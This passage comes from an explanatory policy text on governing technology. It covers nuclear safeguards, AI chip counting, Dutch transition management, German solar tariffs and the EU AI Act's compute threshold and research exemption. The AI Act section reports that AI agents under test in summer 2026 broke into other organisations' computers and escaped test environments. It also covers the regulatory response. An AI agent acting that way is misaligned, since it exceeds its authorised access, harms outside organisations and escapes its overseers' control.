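They also can't count material that a country has never declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency responded with an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples from surfaces and soil. These samples, like the air samples that exposed illegal CFC-11, can reveal activity that isn't in any records.

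### Kennedy's warning and the nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm that it has them. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the lower number does not simply mean that his forecast was wrong.

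The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot explain all of the gap between the number of nuclear powers Kennedy feared and the actual number. He also feared that there would be ten by 1970, the year the treaty came into force, but there were only six, counting Israel. Much of the gap had therefore opened before the treaty could bind anyone, although negotiations had been under way since the mid-1960s.

Alliances explain a large part of the restraint, especially among the countries best able to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry but relied on American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan worked towards weapons in the 1970s, the United States used their dependence on American support to make them stop. Cost mattered too. Sweden studied building a bomb for years and gave up partly because it would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. Many other countries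 could not have built one.

The effect of joining the treaty is hard to isolate, as it was with the Manchester association's boilers, because countries that did not want nuclear weapons were the most likely to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study, and still found that membership made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

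The treaty and the alliances also worked together. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, and inspections gave its neighbours some assurance that it was keeping its promise. The treaty probably made it easier for countries to stay without weapons once they had another reason to do so. Nobody can say with confidence how many more countries would have built weapons without it.

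### The thousand reactors that America expected

Governments also tried to spread nuclear technology to provide cheap electricity. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the country would have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year.

The government had strong policy tools. It paid for research, supplied enriched fuel and limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. But it did not control electricity demand or the cost of building reactors. Demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which would have multiplied it more than sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Construction also took longer and cost far more than utilities had expected, and new orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

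American utilities built for a high forecast, as in Collingridge's hedging circle, but electricity became more expensive and consumers did not use enough to justify the plants. France went much further, with a single state-owned utility that built reactors to a few standard designs. By 2000, France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, while the United States got about a fifth. Promotion can work, but neither subsidies nor bans guarantee that a target will be met.

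### Whether AI has a material to count

Neither treaty eliminated an invention. The Montreal Protocol reduced the quantity of certain chemicals to almost nothing and influenced what replaced them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons and set terms for civil nuclear energy, but it did not limit the number of bombs, and the world's stockpile kept growing after 1970, reaching about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

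Knowledge of how to build a bomb also spread. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. They still could not have built it without plutonium, which is why safeguards can work even when the science is widely known.

Critics of the comparison with AI object that software has no equivalent of plutonium. A trained AI model is a file and, unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium, it can be copied while the original stays in place. An inspector who finds nothing missing therefore cannot tell whether a thief or buyer has a copy.

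Supporters of the comparison answer that inspectors could count AI chips instead. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies design and even fewer can manufacture. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The chips sit in large datacentres that use a lot of electricity, so a large training run would be hard to hide. Rivals would still need ways to verify one another's counts.

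| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A few chemical companies | A few governments and companies | A few companies |
| Can people do without it? | Yes, with other gases | Yes for electricity, no for a bomb | Not for frontier AI |
| What inspectors can count | Tonnes made and traded | Kilograms in each plant | Chips sold and installed |
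| Amount needed to do harm | Roughly constant | Roughly constant | Falls as methods improve |

The last row shows the main weakness of the reply. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After four years about 123 chips would be enough, and an inspectorate built to find large datacentres would miss them. A limit on chips could still delay the spread of that ability by several years, which may be long enough to prepare defences.

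The chips also have many ordinary uses, so a strict limit would restrict valuable research and services along with dangerous training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by offering civil technology in exchange for inspection. But governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index counted in 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. An agreement among governments would therefore have to bind companies that own most of the chips. Inspectors would also have to act before a training run ended, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

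## The energy transition: Dutch transition management and solar subsidies

Giving up fossil fuels is a larger change than giving up CFCs, which were used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans. A country has to change its power stations, cars, heating and steelworks, along with the taxes and habits that depend on them. In 2001 the Dutch government adopted a theory of how to guide a transition of this size and set out to apply it. Germany instead guaranteed a price for renewable electricity, and did far more than the Netherlands to make solar power cheap.

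### Niches, regimes and the landscape

The Dutch policy grew out of research on past transitions, such as those from sailing ships to steamships and from horses to cars. Researchers usually describe these transitions with a three-level model, which Wesche and Hendriks (2026) apply to German electricity in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*.

New technologies begin in niches, protected settings where people can use and improve them before they can compete in ordinary markets. Solar panels powered satellites long before they were practical on roofs. Above the niche is the regime, the established system with its rules and habits. The landscape consists of wider pressures, such as wars, recessions and accidents, that neither newcomers nor established firms control. In the simplest version of the model, a technology improves in its niche until pressure from the landscape weakens the regime,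 and the technology then takes over. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 was one such pressure, and it led German farmers and opponents of nuclear power to put up wind turbines.

Regimes resist change because of lock-in, which has economic, social and political causes. A utility that has paid for a coal plant will run it as long as the revenue covers fuel and upkeep. Engineers keep to the methods they know, and drivers arrange their lives around petrol cars. Established firms also lobby to keep rules that favour them. These causes can strengthen one another. For example, more petrol cars on the road lead to more filling stations, which make petrol cars more convenient.

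Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, point out a puzzle in the research. Work on directed technical change shows that policy can redirect invention, so it is unclear why lock-in lasts so long. But if lock-in is as strong as its theorists believe, it is unclear why transitions ever happen.

Part of the answer may be that a transition need not always displace the old regime. Wesche and Hendriks describe established firms that gradually adapt, or that absorb a new technology and then change more than they intended. Researchers increasingly see outright replacement of the old system as the exception. Established firms can therefore speed up a transition as well as obstruct it, and the Dutch programme relied heavily on them.

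### The Dutch working cycle

The Netherlands had already managed one energy transition. After the discovery of a huge gas field at Slochteren in 1959, the government formed a gas company with Shell and Esso, bought out opposing interests and persuaded households to switch. By the end of the 1960s natural gas had taken over the Dutch gas supply. The government had known which fuel it wanted and had plenty of it, whereas in 2001 nobody knew which mixture of technologies would replace fossil fuels.

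Transition management was a method for acting without that knowledge. René Kemp, Jan Rotmans and Derk Loorbach developed it with policy-makers and later evaluated its use. Their paper *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy* (2007) starts from a premise close to the passage view, that sustainable development "is not about an identifiable end state". A government should therefore choose a direction but avoid committing too early to any one route.

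The method works in a cycle. Participants first agree on what is wrong with the present system and describe several possible futures. They then choose paths that might lead to these futures, test them in small experiments, and use the results to revise their descriptions and choose new experiments. The Ministry of Economic Affairs ran the energy programme through platforms, groups of about ten people from business, government, research and campaigning organisations. Over six years the platforms chose 28 paths, including hydrogen vehicles, energy-efficient greenhouses and imported biomass.

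A €35 million fund supported the experiments. To qualify, a project had to belong to an official path, give outside parties an important role, and state what each participant hoped to learn. Projects included buses that ran on natural gas, heating from biogas, and a scheme to supply greenhouses with carbon dioxide, which makes plants grow faster.

Kemp and colleagues judged the programme against six problems that face anyone trying to steer a long transition.

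| Problem | Answer in the model | Dutch experience by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the goal | Agree on broad criteria and keep discussing them | The platforms wanted clean, affordable and secure energy, with half the carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 |
| Long-term effects are uncertain | Experiment on a small scale and keep designs flexible | The platforms had many paths to explore but studied long-term effects only superficially |
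| Many parties share power | Decide jointly | Six ministries shared a directorate, and the platforms chose the paths |
| Politicians have short horizons | Build institutions that outlast governments | The programme survived four changes of government, partly because it attracted little political attention |
| Early steps may not lead to the distant goal | Work backwards from visions to experiments | The fund paid for experiments, but nobody had planned how to expand the successful ones |
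| New solutions can cause lock-in too | Support a range of options and review it | The range was broad, but the criteria concentrated on carbon dioxide |

The answer to uncertainty comes partly from Collingridge. Like him, Kemp and colleagues recommend equipment with a short life and low capital cost.

Their main criticism is that established firms had too large a role. Businesses held 35 of the 72 seats on the six platforms, while campaigning organisations held nine. The director of Shell in the Netherlands led the task force that wrote the national action plan, which recommended a new coal-gasification plant and a new nuclear plant. The platforms disliked both proposals. Few outsiders took part, partly by their own choice. The largest consumer organisation declined to join because it felt it knew too little about energy innovation.

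Kemp and his two colleagues, who designed the model, treat the dominance of established firms as a departure from it. But the model may encourage that dominance, because it relies on voluntary cooperation with people who have money and expertise, and in energy most of those people work for established firms. Kern and Smith (2008), who did not design the policy, also warn in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?* that the existing energy regime might capture it.

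*The governance of sustainable socio-technical transitions* (Smith, Stirling and Berkhout, 2005) classifies transitions by how well the parties coordinate their response to pressure and by whether the resources for change come from inside or outside the regime. A deliberate transition led by outsiders needs both coordination and outside resources. The Dutch programme was coordinated, but it drew much of its money and knowledge from the regime, so it was more likely to renew the old system gradually. Kemp and colleagues found no plans to phase out unsustainable technologies, and the taxes and environmental rules needed to change the energy supply had not followed.

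### The end of the programme

In April 2010 the programme's director was still presenting ambitious national targets for 2020: a 30 per cent cut in carbon dioxide, a 20 per cent share for renewable energy and a 2 per cent improvement in efficiency every year (Brouwer, 2010, *Energy Transition*). A centre-right coalition took office that October. According to Elektor's *The Dutch lose faith in windmills*, the previous government had promised a German company up to €4.5 billion for two offshore wind farms, and the new one decided to avoid subsidies on that scale.

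In January 2011 the economics minister, Maxime Verhagen, withdrew the decree that had created the programme's steering body, effective 1 January (Staatscourant, *intrekking van het Instellingsbesluit Regieorgaan Energietransitie Nederland*, 2011). Energy became one of nine "top sectors", industries the government considered crucial to the economy and wanted to support. Elektor's *Energy is too important to be left to politics* describes this as the abandonment of an actual transition policy.

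The programme had therefore lasted about a decade, although its plans extended to 2050. Its early obscurity had protected it from changes of government, but also meant that few voters would miss it. Its results were also modest. In 2010, renewables supplied a little under a tenth of Dutch electricity, roughly half the share in the European Union as a whole. This figure shows that ten years of visions and experiments had not made up for weaker policy elsewhere, but it cannot show that the programme failed, because the programme was only one part of Dutch energy policy and aimed at long-term change.

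### Shove and Walker's critique

In 2007, while the programme was still running, the sociologist Elizabeth Shove and the geographer Gordon Walker questioned the method in *CAUTION! Transitions ahead*. They asked who manages a transition, and on whose authority. A minister answers to parliament, but nobody had elected the members of a platform. Inviting more people does not necessarily solve this, because an organiser can use participation to co-opt critics and weaken their objections.

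They also questioned how anyone chooses the goal. People who all want "sustainable" energy can disagree about what it includes. The British government of the time counted nuclear power as sustainable, but many environmentalists did not. What makes a future socially benign is even more contentious, since people disagree about whether it has to be more equal. A vision of 2050 can hide these conflicts by describing the goal in words that each side reads differently.

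Their most basic objection is that ministries, researchers and energy companies belong to the system they want to change, which limits what they can see. The word "management" wrongly suggests a person outside the system who can see all of it and control it. Somebody also has to decide where the system ends. If officials define it as electricity supply, they exclude the habits that determine how much electricity people want.

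Shove and Walker argue that this happens often because managers attend to the transitions they want and miss the ones already under way. For example, air conditioning had spread to countries where people used to manage without it, and daily showers had become normal. *Governing transitions in the sustainability of everyday life* (Shove and Walker, 2010) later examined showering in more detail, alongside London's congestion charge. Shove and Walker also complained that researchers had written much about launching new systems and very little about closing old ones.

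Rotmans and Kemp (2008) replied in *Detour Ahead* that by managing they mean adjusting and influencing rather than command and control. Participants run many small experiments, continue the successful ones and abandon the failures, then revise their vision and begin again.

This answers the objection about the manager's position well. A ministry that pays for a biogas trial can judge whether the trial worked, and stop funding it if it did not, without a view of the whole energy system. Scharpf's ministers had the same kind of influence when they bargained with unions and firms from inside the political system.

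The reply is weaker on who chooses the goal, because somebody has to decide what counts as a successful experiment. Suppose a city tries buses that run on natural gas. They produce less soot than diesel buses but need filling stations that tie the city to gas for decades. A gas company could reasonably call the trial a success, and a climate campaigner could call it a failure just as reasonably. Businesses held nearly half the seats on the platforms and campaigners an eighth, so the platforms' composition could easily have decided such disputes. The complaint about closing old systems also still holds, since the Dutch had no plan to close theirs.

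Shove and Walker go too far in the other direction when they call the system "unsteerable" and the effects of intervention inherently unpredictable, though they accept that people may need an illusion of control to act at all. Some interventions have a direct effect that is easy to predict, even when their wider consequences are not. For example, if a government offers to buy solar electricity for more than it costs to generate, people will put up solar panels.

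### The feed-in tariff

A feed-in tariff is a guaranteed price for renewable electricity. Germany's first, in 1990, required utilities to buy renewable power at 90 per cent of the retail price. The bill got through parliament almost unnoticed because the government was busy with reunification. The tariff made onshore wind turbines worth building, but it was far below the cost of solar power. The Renewable Energy Act of 2000 set a separate tariff for each technology and guaranteed it for twenty years. Solar power earned about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the wholesale price.

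A household that wanted to borrow money for panels could now show the bank what they would earn over two decades. Neither the household nor the government needed a view on the energy system of 2050. Wesche and Hendriks report that in 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought renewables were unlikely ever to supply more than 4 per cent of German electricity. By 2022 they supplied 44.6 per cent. The tariff worked even though politicians had badly misjudged where the policy would lead.

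Their ignorance did make it expensive. A tariff fixes the price and leaves the quantity open, which is the choice Weitzman analysed. Suppose solar power costs 35 cents to generate and the tariff is 40, leaving a profit of 5 cents. If panels become cheaper and the cost drops to 25 cents before officials revise the tariff, the profit triples and many more people apply. This is roughly what happened in Germany, where people installed more than 7 gigawatts of panels in each year from 2010 to 2012, at least twice what the government had planned.

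Consumers paid through a surcharge on their bills, which rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the annual charge rose from about €46 to €218. Officials cut the tariffs several times, and from 2017 they held auctions for a fixed amount of new capacity, so they could control the quantity while bidders determined the price.

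The tariff also created political support for itself. When utilities persuaded the government to propose lower tariffs in 1997, environmental groups, farmers, metalworkers and churches protested, and parliament rejected the proposal. Households, farmers and other newcomers owned most of the new equipment, while the established utilities produced only 6.5 per cent of renewable electricity in 2010. As the passage view would predict, the transition had changed the people who steered it, and for a time this strengthened the policy. Opponents then used rising surcharges as an argument against the tariff, and auctions suited large companies better than farmers. No comparable group ever had money at stake in the survival of Dutch transition management.

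### The learning curve

Germany's subsidies had effects far beyond its borders because factories became better at making panels as they made more of them. Engineers describe this with a learning curve:

cost = C0·(Q/Q0)^(−b).

Here Q is the total number of units the industry has ever produced, C0 is the cost of a unit when that total was Q0, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Since the 1970s, the price of solar panels has dropped by roughly 20 per cent for each doubling of total production, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, total production is 1,024 times its starting level and the cost is 0.8^10, or 0.107, of what it was, a reduction of about 89 per cent.

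| Doublings of total production | Cost of a $100 panel, falling 20% per doubling | Cost if it falls only 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $90 |
| 5 | $33 | $59 |
| 10 | $11 | $35 |

The curve can justify a temporary subsidy, but the cost of the subsidy depends heavily on b, which no government in 1990 could have been sure of. Suppose an industry has made a million panels, each new one costs $100, and customers will buy without help once the cost reaches $30. If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, total production has to grow 42-fold before the subsidy can end, and the subsidies total about $480 million. If the cost falls by only 10 per cent per doubling, production has to grow about 2,750-fold and the subsidies total almost $15 billion, about thirty times as much.

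The curve is also only a correlation. More production makes panels cheaper, but cheaper panels also increase sales, and some savings come from research or cheaper silicon. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They attributed roughly 60 per cent of the decline in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market.

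The curve also doesn't predict the price of electricity exactly. Wesche and Hendriks report that the average cost of power from new large solar plants fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2020. The world's solar capacity grew about eighteenfold in that decade, a little over four doublings, which at a 20 per cent learning rate would have cut the cost by only about 60 per cent. Cheaper loans, larger projects and sunnier sites probably explain part of the difference.

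### From German buyers to Chinese factories

Germany's solar industry at first seemed to be another benefit of the tariff. Its sales grew from €201 million in 2000 to €7 billion in 2008. But the tariff paid for electricity from any panel, wherever the panel was made, and Chinese manufacturers expanded quickly to supply German buyers. They bought production equipment from Western firms and had cheap credit and support from local governments. As the price of their panels fell, many German manufacturers went bankrupt.

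China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011, which gave its factories a large market at home. By 2022 it had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency. German consumers had paid for much of the early learning. Germany's tariff made clean power cheaper for the world but failed to keep a solar industry in Germany.

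Solar deployment has since grown much larger. China's energy administration reported 315 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025, more than twice what Germany has installed in its entire history. This brought China's total to about 1,200 gigawatts. New large solar plants worldwide produced power for an average of about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down from around 40 in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

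The Netherlands also expanded solar power, after its transition programme had ended. It now has one of the highest solar capacities per person in the world, largely because households could subtract the power they exported from the power they used. Dutch households responded to this simple financial benefit much as German households had to theirs.

Such responses can be abrupt. China's government announced that new solar projects connected from June 2025 would have to sell their power at market prices. Developers rushed to connect before the deadline, adding about 93 gigawatts in May and then only about 14 in June. An official who judged the policy by May's figures would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as Lucas would have expected.

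### Which policies cut emissions

Cheap solar panels do not by themselves reduce emissions, because a country can install them and go on burning coal. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Science, 2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022, looking for those that had greatly reduced emissions.

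Stechemesser and colleagues looked first for drops in emissions and then for policies that might explain them, whereas most studies of this kind start with a policy and measure its effect. For buildings, electricity, industry and transport in each country, they estimated what emissions should have been, given the size of the economy, the population, the weather and trends in other countries. They then used a machine-learning method to search for sudden, lasting drops below that level. After finding the drops, they checked whether the country had introduced or tightened a policy within about two years of each one. This order made it harder to favour well-known policies.

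They matched 63 large breaks with policies, with an average fall of about 19 per cent in a sector's emissions. Most breaks involved several tools, and most tools worked better in combination than alone. The main exception was taxes, which could produce large reductions by themselves. Bans on coal plants or petrol cars appeared among the successes only when a price or tax accompanied them. Britain, for example, combined a minimum carbon price with subsidies for renewables and a date for closing its coal plants. Prices had the most effect in industry and electricity, where firms compare costs closely, while households responded better to a mixture of rules and incentives.

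Together, the 63 breaks cut carbon dioxide emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes, whereas the world emits more than 37 billion tonnes from fossil fuels every year. The method detects only large and fairly sudden changes, so the other policies may also have reduced emissions. It would miss, for example, a policy that cut emissions by 1 per cent a year for twenty years.

It would also miss the German tariff's most important effect. Stechemesser and colleagues compared each country with others, so a policy that made solar panels cheaper everywhere would lower emissions in the comparison countries too. Their results are good evidence about how a country can cut its own emissions quickly, but much weaker evidence about how to make a new technology affordable.

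### Fressoz's objection

Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science, doubts that an energy transition has ever taken place. In *More and More and More* (2024), he argues that new sources of energy have added to the old ones and often increased demand for them. In the early twentieth century, Britain used more wood to prop up the tunnels of its coal mines than it had burned as fuel in the mid-eighteenth. Oil later depended on steel for pipelines and cars, and steelmakers used coal. Measured in tonnes, the world used more of nearly everything, although a chart of percentages makes coal appear to replace wood and oil appear to replace coal.

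If he is right, the model of niches and regimes describes something that happens less often than its users think. A technology can leave its niche and win new markets while the old regime keeps growing.

World totals for 2025 mostly support him. The International Energy Agency estimated that coal use reached a record of about 8.85 billion tonnes, almost twice the 2000 level. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels also reached a record, about 1 per cent above 2024.

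In electricity, growth in solar and wind is beginning to exceed growth in demand. The world used 369 terawatt-hours more electricity in the first half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Ember, a research group that tracks power generation. Solar generation grew by 306 terawatt-hours and wind by 97, a total of 403, while generation from coal and gas fell slightly. An analysis published by the news site Carbon Brief in January 2026 found that coal power fell in both China and India in 2025, for the first time in half a century.

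Individual countries have gone much further. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. Fressoz could answer that gas and imports replaced some of the coal, and that Britain buys goods from countries that still burn it. But British power companies now burn less coal, so a new source can replace an old one when a government also makes the old one more expensive and sets a date for phasing it out.

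New demand could still absorb the clean supply. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world total. The International Energy Agency expects this to more than double by 2030, with renewables meeting only about half of the increase. In Gui and Dai's model, an AI developer uses all the available clean power and then buys fossil power as well if the value of a more capable system grows at least as fast as the energy it needs. Investment in renewables can therefore allow more AI without eliminating fossil fuels. This result is theoretical, but it matches the pattern that Fressoz found in coal and timber. In the first half of 2025, wind and solar generation grew by only 34 terawatt-hours more than electricity demand did, about a twelfth of what data centres used in 2024.

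## The European Union's AI Act and the limits of product law

Most of the policies that changed Europe's energy supply worked through prices, but for artificial intelligence the European Union used the kind of law it applies to toys, lifts and medical devices. Its AI Act of 2024 is the clearest attempt so far to govern AI as a product. This approach suits software that does one job but is a poor fit for general-purpose models, so legislators wrote a separate chapter for them.

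### How the Act borrows from product-safety law

European product law makes manufacturers show that a product is safe for its stated use before they sell it. The AI Act therefore starts from a system's intended purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

The AI Act sets a system's risk class by its purpose. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and classes others as high-risk, including hiring, lending, exam marking and border control. Companies that offer chatbots have to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and most other software carries no new duties. The same code can therefore fall into two classes: if a company sells one ranking program to a streaming service for ordering films and to a bank for ordering job applicants,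 only the bank's version is high-risk.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Providers can usually do this themselves, although AI in a medical device generally needs an outside examiner. If a system follows an official European technical standard, the authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

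Most of these duties depend on the moment when the provider places the system on the market, that is, first makes it available in the Union. This gives regulators a definite point at which to intervene, as a company's application to plant a modified crop did.

### Why general-purpose models needed a separate chapter

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after generative AI spread rapidly, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, an introductory note to the Act. A language model has no intended purpose in the Act's sense. Its provider could truthfully describe its purpose as "any lawful task", which would put the model in every risk class or none.

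The lack of a specific intended purpose also makes general-purpose AI harder to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares it with software built for one task. Testers can check a loan-default program's predictions against loans whose outcomes are known, and others can repeat the test. A general-purpose model might write a children's story, draft a contract or screen job applicants, and each use raises different concerns. Benchmarks test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results may reveal little about how the model will perform in a particular office.

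Wang and colleagues point out that the features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the amount of computation used in training. They conclude that rules for the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

The Act puts general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

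This chapter keeps some features of product law. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains that providers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply until a European standard exists, and that following the standard will give them the usual presumption of conformity. But they do not need a certificate before they release a model.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would then take almost seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million.

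A compute threshold like this has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an official can check it against records of chip use. But it only stands in for capability, and the relationship between the two changes as researchers find better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs

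10^25 / r^t

operations to match a model that was at the threshold. If r is 3, that is about 3.7 × 10^23 operations after three years. The training run that cost $14 million would cost about $500,000, even if chips had become no cheaper.

Estimates of r vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Besiroglu and Erdil, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the fall had reached about fourfold a year.

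| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

After five years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 210, so nobody could have written a reliable schedule of reductions into the law in 2024.

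Some of the Act's duties still apply to models below the threshold. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines on the scope of these duties that the Commission adopted in July 2025, which use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer could match the original model with fewer than 10^23 operations after a little over four years. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each answer, which training compute does not measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law even if nobody is trying to evade the rule.

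The drafters expected some of this. The Commission can put a model in the upper tier by its own decision, whatever the model's training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already there, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, according to the text of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. It would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This is much quicker than passing a new law and resembles the Montreal Protocol's rule for speeding up cuts.

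It is less clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the upper tier is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. If the best developers train with 10^27 operations, a model trained with 10^25 may no longer be among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models exist, and as such a model takes less compute to train, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering it. By Tinbergen's rule, a single threshold cannot both track the most advanced models and keep covering dangerous older ones.

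The threshold still helps catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, because this usually happens in models with large training budgets. As with a limit on chips, a government would then have to prepare before cheaper models gain the same ability.

### Harm before a model reaches the market

A toy-maker can break prototypes in the workshop without endangering anyone outside, so product law has little reason to regulate the workshop. The AI Act follows the same logic. According to Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. *Recital 25*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the exclusion covers research aimed at developing a product.

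The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. That description would suit a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, but it poorly fits the incidents of summer 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

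Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exclusion puts those tests out of the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model has left the test environment and affected the EU market.

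The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape. It does less to prevent one, because a company would learn that the Act covered its test only after the test had gone wrong. It also depends on where the damage occurs, since an agent that broke into a company with no European business might not affect any EU market.

A better argument for the Commission is that some duties cover development as well as sale. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that Article 55 requires providers of upper-tier models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. Lexis+, a legal information service, reports that the Commission's guidance accepts that some duties relate to development. On this view, a provider could be at fault for failing to assess how a model might escape, even if the test itself was exempt. The argument is easiest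 to make about a model already on sale, because the testing then happens after release.

It is hardest to argue that the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company could also keep its best model in-house permanently and use it to develop the next one. The paper examines several ways to bring such use within the Act, for instance by arguing that the company has put an AI system into service for itself, or that people in the Union use its output. Apollo Research points out, however, that the Act's article on scope mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service. A company could therefore argue that a model it never sells is outside the chapter written for the most dangerous models.

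### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

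The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 AI companies received them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there had been, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

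In early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them, though several news organisations called its inquiries an investigation. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected it to open proceedings that month or in January.

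Most of the Act's original product rules are not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. One new ban did start on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Product law handles this kind of rule well, because the forbidden use is easy to define and an app store can remove the product.

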